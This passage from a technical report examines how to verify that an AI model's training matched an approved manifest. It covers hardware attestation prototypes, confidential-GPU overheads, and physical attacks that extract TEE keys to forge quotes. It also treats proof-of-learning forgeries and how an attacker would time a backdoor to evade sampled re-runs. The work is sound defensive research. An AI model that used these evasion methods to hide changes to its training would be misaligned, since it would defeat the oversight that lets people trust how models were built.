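PAL\*M, which uses a multiset hash to track training data, is the fullest published test of this approach on a language model. Chantasantitam and colleagues built it in January 2026 on a server with Intel TDX and one H100 in confidential mode. A request specifies an operation, such as training or fine-tuning, and includes a challenge. The virtual machine loads the inputs, hashes them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The operation's name, the challenge and the digests go into the report data. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.

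For a training run, the hashed items are the model's architecture, the training data, the configuration, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the finished model. For fine-tuning, they include the starting model. A reviewer can link evidence from successive steps, such as preprocessing, fine-tuning and a single answer the model gives a user. Another operation proves that an ordinary digest and a multiset total belong to the same dataset. The example job would need this operation because its manifest contains the digest of an index, while the run produces a total.

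The researchers trained GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the example model. They ran each operation twice, once with the data loaded into protected memory and hashed there, and once with the program reading records from an untrusted disk and hashing each one as it arrived. The percentages are the overheads they reported.

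| Operation | Data in memory | Data read from disk | Time without and with PAL\*M, from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.61% | 401 and 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19% | 1.40% | 258 and 262 minutes |
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | 0.44% | 37.64% | 236 and 379 seconds |
| Computing statistics on BookCorpus | 0.021% | 42.50% | 332 and 577 minutes |

The percentages are shares of the total time with PAL\*M running, which understates the largest overheads. Compared with running without it, preprocessing took about 60% longer, the statistics about 74% longer, and training GPT-2 6% longer.

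Hashing one record took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation. Training GPT-2 on a record took 43 milliseconds and fine-tuning Llama took 311, so hashing added little to either. Preprocessing took about 4 milliseconds per record, so hashing increased that time by more than half. But a company has to preprocess a dataset only once, and can reuse the evidence for every later job.

At 2.4 milliseconds per record, hashing the 1,536,000 chats that the example job reads would take about an hour of processor time, or about two minutes for each of 32 processes in a 48-hour job. The method's relative overhead is slightly higher in the Llama test than it would be in the example, because the test adjusted only a small add-on to the model, which takes less computing than changing all 8 billion weights. All of these comparisons start from a virtual machine that already uses TDX, so they leave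 out the overhead of confidential computing itself.

The researchers also analyzed the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. They described the messages between the parties and listed security goals, such as that nobody can forge a quote or pass off an old one as new. Tamarin checked every way an attacker who controls the host and network could intercept, change or replay the messages, and found no violation. The proof treats hash functions and signatures as unbreakable. It also starts after the GPU and virtual machine have set up their encrypted connection, so it doesn't model an attacker who swaps the GPU. It doesn't cover bugs in PAL\*M's Python code or in the training program.

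A regulator who examines a model in March can't have sent a random number as the challenge to a training job that ran in December, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a time stamp. The invented company's own verifier is running when the job starts, so it can supply a random number.

PAL\*M doesn't yet cover training on several machines, so it can't be used for the example job or for nearly all large ones. The verifier can multiply the machines' multiset totals together, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how it should handle the rest of the evidence from many machines, and how the job should cope with a corrupt machine. This is harder for large runs, because their machines would have to produce new evidence at every restart.

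### Atlas and the missing GPU

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system built at Intel, covers more of the model's history but verifies less of the computation. It tracks data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. At each stage, a helper program runs beside the main one in a TDX virtual machine and hashes the inputs and outputs. It signs a record with a key from the trusted execution environment and publishes it in a tamper-evident log. Each record contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a reviewer can trace a model back to the raw data.

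The researchers tested the design by fine-tuning two kinds of small language model, BERT and a reranker (a model that sorts search results by relevance), and report that it added less than 8% to training time. They call these results preliminary and don't give the individual times, so the figure is weaker evidence than PAL\*M's.

Atlas's records can show that approved code in a genuine virtual machine sent approved data to a GPU and saved the weights that came back. Atlas doesn't attest the GPU, so the records would look the same if someone had tampered with the GPU's firmware. Spoczynski and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to fill this gap, and they leave training across several machines to future work. PAL\*M points out that Atlas hashes whole files, so data that the program reads from disk during the run could change after it is hashed (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap).

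A company with older GPUs that lack a confidential mode can use the method in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). It keeps the model, the optimizer and the random numbers in a trusted execution environment on the main processor, and sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU. The protected program recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results to check them. The paper uses this method for differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one record, but the check would work for other training too.

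Sampling finds large-scale cheating much more easily than a single false result. If the protected program recomputed 1% of the training steps, a GPU that falsified one step would escape detection 99% of the time. If it falsified 300 steps, the program would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The company also has to run the recomputation on slow processors, and the trusted environment has to handle every update to the weights, which would be a heavy burden for a model with 8 billion weights.

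### A snapshot of the starting state

A quote can't reveal the attack in the last row of the table of changes. The registers hold digests of the software that the virtual machine loaded, but they don't show whether someone later exploited a bug in that software to make it do something else. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of PAL\*M's designers, makes this objection to their own system and cites known bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and pickle-based loading. An attacker could use such a bug to replace a model's weights after the launcher has hashed them, or to make the program call the wrong function. The evidence would still be genuine, because the attack changes neither the files nor the registers.

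This matters for the example job because its confidential virtual machine contains all of PyTorch and many other libraries, and the job loads data that outsiders wrote. The processor keeps the host out but treats everything inside the virtual machine as one unit. A bug in a little-used library could therefore affect the code that computes the digests.

The researchers' remedy, EVOLVE, produces evidence about an operation while it runs. Before deployment, a modified compiler inserts a check before almost every write to memory, leaving out only temporary variables that can't reach the protected areas. It also inserts a check before every indirect call, in which the program looks up the address of the function to call while it runs. Attackers often overwrite such addresses to redirect a program. A small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware performs the checks and keeps four flags:

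- The requested operation started.
- It finished.
- No code made a forbidden write. Only the requested operation may write to the output, and nothing except the monitor may change the input or the flags.
- No indirect call went to another operation or into the monitor's private code.

The monitor then puts the input, output and flags into the report data. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags equal 1. The researchers used a formal tool to prove that the individual checks behave as specified, but the proofs don't cover the entire monitor.

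The EVOLVE tests used classifiers that choose between a few categories, running on a processor without a GPU. A request took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees (models that sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions) and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks, where the worst case was 3.73 times. These figures include the time to produce the quote. The model's calculation alone took up to 6.95 times as long, because some small networks do little arithmetic between one write and the next. The slowdown was still less than two milliseconds per request.

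All of these tests used inference, which means running a finished model, and the largest model took up 29 megabytes. Training writes to memory far more. Checking a write takes about half a microsecond, so checking 8 billion weights one at a time would take more than an hour for every training step. A real design would check weights in blocks, but the more basic problem is that on a GPU, the writes happen where EVOLVE's monitor can't detect them. EVOLVE also requires programs that run directly on the firmware without an operating system, and NVIDIA's driver needs one.

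EVOLVE's rules also don't cover all the attacks that motivate them. If an attacker tricks the approved operation into writing a wrong answer to its own output, every flag stays at 1 because the write comes from permitted code. EVOLVE shows that the right part of the program produced the output, but a bug in that part can still make the output wrong.

*EnclaveX* (2026) offers a less thorough check that covers training and fine-tuning. Its module in the virtual machine's kernel measures machine-learning programs while they run and gives them decryption keys only if they pass. EnclaveX also turns off a feature that lets administrators copy a program's memory. This protects the job from people who can log in to the virtual machine, but an attacker who takes over the kernel can defeat the module. EVOLVE avoids relying on the guest's operating system for that reason.

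For the example job, the company can respond by putting less in the virtual machine. The launcher can run in a separate virtual machine from the training program, so that a bug in PyTorch doesn't give an attacker access to the code that signs the record. The company can also disable remote logins, forbid pickle files and block the network. These steps give an attacker fewer ways in, but the quote still can't show whether someone got in.

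### Where companies use attestation

The best-known deployed system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. An Apple device sends a request only to servers that prove they run software Apple has published for inspection. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple introduced the system in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip as the hardware that supports it there. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two engineers at Google, describe it as a platform for serving models.

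Apple's system shows that companies can use attestation across several manufacturers' chips for a service with a very large number of users. It is an easier case than training because each request is short, the servers keep no data between requests, and the software changes only when Apple releases a new version. The checker is also separate from the operator, since the user's phone checks the servers before sending them any messages. In the invented company, the same organisation writes the training code, runs the machines and checks the quotes, so attestation would mainly protect it from its own administrators, or from a cloud provider whose machines it rents.

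Chantasantitam and colleagues cite Anthropic, Brave and OpenAI as exploring confidential virtual machines, but the Anthropic report they cite, written with the security company Pattern Labs, is about inference. NVIDIA also says its GPUs are used for inference in Apple's system. It is unclear from these statements whether any AI company trains its large models under attestation. The public measurements of attested training come from prototypes like PAL\*M, which used one GPU, and none approaches the scale of the runs that would most need approval.

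## What does attested training cost, and how has attestation been broken?

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic at almost full speed. It loses time when data leaves the chip, because the sender must encrypt the data and the receiver must decrypt it and check that nobody altered it. A job on one GPU sends little data off the chip, but GPUs that train a model together exchange gradients at every step, so the slowdown depends mostly on how many GPUs share the work and how often they communicate. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured PAL\*M's overhead on one GPU that was already in confidential mode, so this slowdown is in addition to that overhead.

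### One GPU

Most published figures for a single GPU come from inference. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report that confidential mode on an NVIDIA H200 reduced throughput by 8% for a model with 8 billion weights and by 1% for one with 70 billion. The larger model does more arithmetic for each transfer to or from the GPU, so the transfers affect its throughput less. Training also does a lot of arithmetic on each batch of data, so a one-GPU training job should lose little throughput. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells AI services that run in trusted execution environments.

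The link between the main processor and the GPU slows down most in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from Confidential.ai, another company in this business, reports about 10 gigabytes per second, against more than 50 normally. This hurts programs that keep reloading models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped several language models in and out of one H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher with protection off. A training job, by contrast, loads its weights only when it starts or restarts.

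### Two to eight GPUs

In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes different examples and averages its gradients with the other GPUs'. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how encryption affects this method on two, four and eight GPUs. Their models ranged from ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion.

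With two GPUs, a training step took 2 to 17 times as long as without protection. With four, it took 8.7 times as long on average and about 42 times as long for the GPT-2 models. With eight, it took 16 times as long on average and 82 times as long in the worst case, GPT-2-XL.

The GPUs in these tests average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each GPU makes 2(*n* − 1) passes, and each pass involves one encryption and one decryption, so averaging one group of gradients takes 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU. PyTorch sends gradients in groups as soon as they are ready, so that the GPUs can communicate while they compute. A step with *k* groups therefore takes 4*k*(*n* − 1) operations per GPU. On four GPUs, that is 60 operations for ResNet-50, which has 5 groups, and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL, which has 142.

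Sending fewer, larger groups reduced the slowdown. With the group size raised to 400 megabytes, GPT-2-XL on four GPUs took 3 times as long as without protection, down from 42 times.

These slowdowns are probably much larger than those on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this arrangement, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. Their code came within 16% of real confidential mode on one GPU, but that test involved none of the traffic between GPUs that caused the slowdown. They also trained the GPT-2 models on one example at a time per GPU, so there was little computation to offset the transfers.

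Two sets of tests from 2026 used eight real GPUs in confidential mode. The table converts their results to the time a job takes relative to the same job run without protection.

| Source | GPUs | Training job | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential.ai | B200 (Blackwell) | Model with 41 billion weights | 1.13 |
| Confidential.ai | B200 (Blackwell) | The same, with cheaper 8-bit arithmetic | 1.24 |
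| Confidential.ai | B200 (Blackwell) | Mixture-of-experts model with 43 billion weights | 1.11 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3 70B, small add-on only | 1.42 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4 31B, small add-on only | 1.48 |

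The jobs that compute less per step, because they use faster arithmetic or train only an add-on to the model, slow down more. Differences in models and training software may explain much of the gap between the two companies' results. Verma and Drean also ran each training job only once per mode, and single runs can mislead. Confidential.ai reports that one of its early runs showed a 16% slowdown on a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Its staff restarted the system before each later run.

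The companies also disagree about the cause. Confidential.ai attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found each exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, the previous generation. Hopper doesn't encrypt that link in its eight-GPU mode, so they attribute the delay to the setup work the firmware does before each exchange. If they are right, faster encryption would help only a little.

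Blackwell protects more than Hopper but leaves more work to the GPUs. On Hopper, NVIDIA trusts the switch chips that connect the GPUs, and these chips can add up gradients in transit. Blackwell treats the switch chips as untrusted and sends them only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to add up the gradients themselves.

If the example job slowed as much as the runs that trained all the weights on Blackwell with ordinary arithmetic, its 48 hours would become roughly 53 to 61. That is 1,700 to 1,940 GPU-hours, more than the manifest's limit of 1,536, so the cluster would stop a legitimate job before it finished. The approvers would have to base the limit on a trial run in confidential mode. Engineers would also lose some of their usual tools for diagnosing slow jobs, because NVIDIA turns off detailed timing and profiling in this mode to prevent leaks of protected data.

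### NVIDIA's figures and the Rubin generation

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance. The figure is for inference, with software that NVIDIA helped adapt, on eight Blackwell GPUs running a model with 397 billion weights. Throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Verma and Drean found that one popular inference program without such adaptations took more than twice as long per word under light load.

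NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" across a rack of 72 GPUs for Rubin, its newest generation, but gives no training figures. StorageReview describes this system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with every connection encrypted. The larger unit should help because 72 GPUs, rather than 8, could exchange gradients over NVIDIA's fast internal links, though a run on 16,384 GPUs would still span 228 racks.

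### Many servers

The published training measurements cover at most eight GPUs in one server. Nobody appears to have published the slowdown for a confidential run across several servers, let alone one at frontier scale.

Training across servers will probably hit a new bottleneck. GPUs in different servers normally send data straight to the network card. Confidential.ai reports that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this, so data has to travel from the GPU to its server's CPU, across to the other server's CPU and then to the other GPU, using the slow encrypted link at both ends. Lee and colleagues also expected CPU encryption to become the main constraint beyond eight GPUs.

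For the example job, the effect might be small. Its 8 billion gradients take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the eight GPUs in a server each handle an eighth of them, each GPU sends and receives about 3 gigabytes per step to average them across four servers. At 10 gigabytes per second, that takes 0.3 seconds in each direction. A step lasts about 29 seconds, so the job would lose 1% to 2% of its time, plus the time spent encrypting network traffic. A run that splits the model across servers exchanges partial results many times within each step and could lose far more.

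The TDISP standard would let a GPU and a network card join the protected virtual machine directly, removing the detour, but Confidential.ai's test system did not support it yet.

### Three attacks in autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three ways to undermine attestation evidence, which weakens the case for accepting a slower job to get it. Each requires physical access to a server, because the attacker must attach a device to its memory.

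| Attack | Server memory | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4, the older type | Read and changed memory protected by Intel SGX; falsified evidence from AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Forged evidence from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current type | Extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; passed NVIDIA's GPU check without protection |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX depends on it, because the Intel program that signs TDX quotes runs inside SGX.

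According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, and Intel's verification software accepted the forged quotes. SecurityWeek reports that the device used in the TEE.fail attack also cost under $1,000.

TEE.fail matters most for training because it affects the processors that confidential GPUs depend on. According to the researchers' website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), some of the keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status". A verifier that required the latest firmware would therefore still accept a forged quote. With such a key, an attacker could run an AI job without protection and still present evidence that it was protected.

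All three attacks exploit the same design choice. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data always produces the same encrypted text under the same key. Keysight (2025) adds that the memory encryption doesn't detect when someone restores old contents. Chip makers accepted these weaknesses because encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second. A complete fix would probably require new processors.

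Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither plans to fix it, according to SC Media. Both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products. It is unclear what NVIDIA has changed in response, and a change to the GPU alone could not restore trust in the virtual machine that controls it. Two research designs by Chantasantitam and colleagues, PAL\*M and the newer EVOLVE, also leave physical attacks out of scope.

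Other flaws have needed no physical access. The personal blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat AMD SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and TDXdown and Heckler, which affected Intel TDX in 2024. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD processors could accept malicious versions of microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, but an administrator can exploit them on any machine that hasn't received it.

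### Insiders in the company's own data centre

Confidential computing was designed for customers who rent machines and don't trust the cloud provider's software or administrators. The provider's technicians could attach a device to the memory, but they don't work for the customer and may not know whose job a server is running. The customer's staff can't enter the data center. Renting therefore separates the people with a motive to alter a training run from the people with physical access to the machines.

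An AI developer with its own data centre loses that separation. In the invented company, protection would vary with the insider's role:

| Insider | Does attestation stop them? |
|---|---|
| Engineer who submits different code or settings | Yes, because the digests don't match |
| Administrator who controls the host's software | Mostly; they can still stop the job or exploit an unpatched flaw |
| Administrator who can log in to the virtual machine | Only if the approved image disables logins |
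| Engineer who hides harmful code in the approved image | No |
| Person who can edit the reference values or the verifier | No |
| Technician who can open a server | No, given the equipment and enough time |

Suppose a technician extracts the key from one of the company's servers and gives it to the engineer behind run B, which kept customers' personal data. The engineer could sign a quote with the approved settings digest, `e48a…5f13`, although the job used `90b2…c6d1`, and the verifier would accept the model. The engineer could also use the key to get the key service to release the customers' chats to an unprotected machine.

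If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker doesn't need access to the training company's servers. They can buy their own server, extract its key at home and use it to forge quotes. WireTap demonstrated this kind of weakness on blockchain networks that let anyone's server join, and recommended that such networks require permission first. A training company can similarly keep a list of its own processors, identify them by the certificates that come with their quotes, and reject all others. An attacker would then need access to one of the listed servers.

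Physical security has to protect those. The company can lock the racks, film them and require two people for every repair. An attacker could pass off tampering as a repair, because servers in a large cluster fail so often that another one switched off for 45 minutes wouldn't stand out. A valid attestation quote after the repair wouldn't show that someone had copied the key.

In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run protected jobs directly on dedicated servers at cloud providers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says AI labs operate and verify the machines themselves and keep the provider outside the trusted boundary. This helps protect a lab from its cloud provider, but it gives the lab's own administrators more control, and a signed manifest is partly meant to constrain those administrators.

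### Keeping the reference values current

Attestation also takes staff time, because somebody has to maintain the list of digests the verifier expects. The example job has four machines, but a cluster of 4,096 machines has 32,768 GPUs. At 64 records per GPU report, the verifier compares about 2.1 million GPU records at every full start, as well as the CPU evidence.

Nearly every machine has to pass the check for a large job to start reliably. Suppose one machine in a thousand fails for a harmless reason, such as an unlisted firmware version or a GPU that a technician has repaired. The example job would hit such a failure in about 0.4% of starts, but a job on all 4,096 machines would do so in 98%. The cluster therefore needs spare machines and a rule for replacing one that fails. The spares need updates too, because a server that has been switched off for three months will come back with old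 firmware and fail.

An update usually changes more than one component. A new GPU driver changes the virtual machine's image and may also change the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, so two sets of reference values can change together. Only some combinations of versions work. For the eight-GPU mode on Hopper, NVIDIA requires driver series 570 or later, GPU firmware 1.7.0 or later, and particular versions of the operating system. If the verifier keeps a separate list for each of three components and accepts an old and a new version of each, it accepts eight combinations, although the company may have tested only two. Keeping a single list of accepted combinations is safer.

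Updates also take time to roll out. If the company updates a tenth of its machines each day, the verifier has to accept both versions for ten days, or most of the cluster stops working. If the update fixes a security flaw, an insider can use those ten days to run a job on an unpatched machine. The company can shorten that period by updating the machines that handle restricted data first, and should make the verifier reject the old version as soon as it has updated the last machine.

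If the approvers signed the digest of every firmware version, each maintenance update during a long run would need new signatures, possibly every day on a run like Llama 3's. The manifest can instead fix the virtual machine's image and refer to a separate signed list of approved hardware firmware, which the platform team could update without the approvers. The team could then also approve vulnerable firmware, so changes to the list should need two signatures and leave a permanent record.

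If each of 4,096 machines verified all the others before exchanging gradients, each start would also require nearly 17 million checks. A central verifier could instead check each machine once and issue it a short-lived certificate, but it would be one more service that an insider could corrupt. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, but a run that restarts eight times a day would repeat it at every restart. Confidential.ai's measurements don't include the time attestation takes.

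Some vendors now sell this upkeep. Spectro Cloud offers to keep GPU servers in the state that attestation depends on, while its partner Fortanix checks the evidence and releases the keys. A company that buys such a service should scrutinize it as closely as its own platform team, because whoever controls the servers' firmware and the list of accepted versions can decide what the verifier accepts.

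## Can the finished model be checked against the manifest afterwards?

Attackers can extract the chip keys behind hardware attestation, so a company may not want to rely on the machine that trained the model. It can instead repeat some of the computation on another machine. The training job saves checkpoints and a log as it runs. Afterwards, a verifier picks two checkpoints, re-runs the training between them using the approved image, settings and data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

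Testing the finished model would take less work, but it can miss small changes. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) manipulated parts of a 10,000-step training run to make an image classifier mislabel ten chosen pictures. The manipulation worked on all ten, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Proof-of-learning

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the data and saving checkpoints so that a verifier could later choose which parts of training to check. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into a full protocol. The trainer logs the weights every *k* steps, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats *k* steps and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next saved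 checkpoint. The log passes if the distance stays below a set tolerance.

To save computation, the verifier re-runs only the parts of training with the largest weight changes in each pass over the data. Jia and colleagues expected forged logs to contain abrupt jumps, which this rule would find.

Proof-of-learning is meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who steals a model should need at least as much computation to produce a passing log as honest training would take. An insider who departs from a manifest has done real training and wants to hide part of it, but both can exploit the tolerance allowed when the log is checked.

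In the first published attack, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the forger draws a straight line from a chosen starting point to the stolen weights and presents points along it as checkpoints. The distance between neighbouring points is within the verification tolerance. The forger then alters the training data slightly so that real training from any of these points barely moves the weights.

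In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack worked only with loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% tolerance. A verifier could defeat it by requiring more frequent checkpoints. But they also built attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. One weakness was that the verifier re-runs the largest changes, so a forger who knows this rule can influence which stretches of training are checked. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how small random differences affect training.

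A verifier checking a model against its manifest should therefore choose segments at random, after the log is fixed, and keep the tolerance as small as possible.

### Proof-of-training-data

A log can also misreport the training data even when it records the computation accurately. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this with two techniques.

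The first derives the random seed from the dataset. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a freely chosen 32-bit number and hashes the result. The seed determines the order of the examples and, for a model trained from scratch, the initial weights. Changing one character of one example gives a different order, so a forger can't arrange the data to steer the weights toward a result they want. The trainer can still try different 32-bit numbers, so the manifest should fix the number too.

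The second technique uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

If the job trained on a segment's data, M should jump at the checkpoint after that segment. The verifier can check for this jump using 1% of the examples, without re-running any training. The researchers estimate that these checks use 1.3% of the original training compute.

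They tested the method on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It exposed a log that joined two different runs, because the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. It also exposed fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones. It failed when the trainer secretly added data, since the verifier can't test examples they don't know about. They tried adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more data consisting of computer code, to one segment. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the difference.

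Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. The methods also don't apply to reinforcement learning.

### Why identical jobs give different weights

A verifier who repeats a training segment exactly may still get slightly different weights. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and GPU models with different numbers and sizes of computing units split it differently. Small delays in reading memory can also change the order of additions.

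Differences between a training run and its re-run build up over time. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier twice in full, from the same initial weights and with the same batches, and the two results were about 95% as far apart as two models trained independently. After a single step, the difference was 0.1% of that distance. Re-running training therefore works as a check only over short segments, unless the company removes the differences.

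### Making the results match

Rounding removes most of the small numerical differences between GPUs. If one GPU computes 2.4 and another 2.3, both results round to the whole number 2. But if one computes 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, the results round to 2 and 3, and the runs diverge.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) handles these cases with a log. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic, rounds the result to 32 bits and records the direction of any rounding that was close to the boundary. If the auditor's value is also close to the boundary but on the other side, the auditor copies the trainer's choice. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for an image classifier with 23 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7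 times as long for the auditor.

The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones, so it has to log far more. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step on batches of only 512 tokens, and it should grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the example job's chats average 1,000 tokens, each step processes 500 times as many tokens as those batches, and even a model as small as GPT-2 would produce about 60 terabytes of logs in 6,000 steps.

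Two other methods fix the order of operations instead. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that gives the same result on different GPUs, with less than 30% overhead for large matrix multiplications. RepOps supports a system in which at least two parties run the whole job and settle any disagreement by re-running a small part, so total compute at least doubles.

A company that controls its own machines can more simply re-run segments on the same type of GPU with the same software. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, did this for fine-tuned add-ons to models with 7 to 14 billion weights and reproduced all 2,100 steps they checked, bit for bit. This required slower, deterministic versions of the GPU programs. For a 7-billion-weight model, the whole system added 13% to the training time with texts of 512 tokens and 50% with texts of 2,048. At those rates, the example job would take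 54 to 72 hours instead of 48. Xia and colleagues also cite Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, so verifiers might eventually not need the same GPU.

Besides its security benefit, exact matching saves storage. The job can record a 32-byte digest of its state after every step, and the verifier can compare digests without storing a copy of the weights for each step.

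Su and colleagues accept small differences but measure them more carefully. Before the real run, they repeat some honest training on different GPUs and record how much the gradients vary. They set limits for many percentiles of those differences, not just one overall distance, so an attacker can't hide a large change to a few numbers behind small changes elsewhere. They tested the method on ten GPU types from NVIDIA and AMD. In one test, an attacker tried to change a chosen answer from a language model by altering its training as much as each method would accept. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, every attempt succeeded against proof-of-learning's distance test, and none succeeded against the gradient test.

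Checking 5% of the segments in a planned run of a million steps would add an estimated 14.3% to the total compute. That estimate is for a job that trains only 24.9 million weights, in one layer of a 4-billion-weight model. The method depends on somebody honestly measuring the limits in advance, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's stored averages.

### How many segments to check

Suppose the example job has 1,000 segments of six steps each, and someone altered *m* of them. If a verifier re-runs *k* segments chosen at random, each choice misses the altered ones with probability 1 − m/1000. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

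1 − (1 − m/1000)<sup>k</sup>.

The exact chance is slightly higher because the verifier never picks the same segment twice. With *k* = 50, the results are:

| Altered segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 92% |

Re-running 50 segments would take about 2.4 hours on 32 GPUs, or 77 GPU-hours, and would catch most departures from the manifest that affect the whole run. For example, re-running almost any segment of run B would give different weights, because that run's settings left personal data in the chats.

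A single altered segment is much harder to catch. Later segments start from the altered weights and compute correctly, so there is only one mismatch even though the change affects the finished model. Six steps cover 1,536 chats, more than enough to hold the 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in tests by Souly and colleagues. Those documents were spread through the training data, however, and a backdoor planted in only six steps might fade with further training. An attacker would therefore probably choose the last segment.

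The verifier should therefore always re-run the last segment and the first one after every restart, in addition to the random ones. An attacker who knows this will alter a different segment, which the verifier will have a 5% chance of catching. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000 segments. Making the segments longer doesn't help, because the chance of catching one altered stretch is always the share of the run that the verifier repeats. A company might reasonably repeat all of a 1,536 GPU-hour fine-tuning job, but repeating a frontier model's training run would double a very large bill.

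Experiments roughly match the formula. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested small networks with up to 500,000 weights and had the trainer skip part of the work and fake the log. With ten segments checked, the formula gives a pass rate of at most 35% for runs with a tenth of their steps faked. The measured rate was between 31% and 49%. When half the steps were faked, no runs passed. One faked run passed even though the verifier had picked a partly faked segment, because the tolerance for that network was loose. GPU programs for image networks don't always give the same result when rerun, so in some cases Nguyen and colleagues had to accept an error as large as 84% of the distance the weights had moved.

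They also tried to detect faked runs from statistics such as the size of each gradient. None of their detectors did much better than chance, because the forger had copied the statistics from genuine training.

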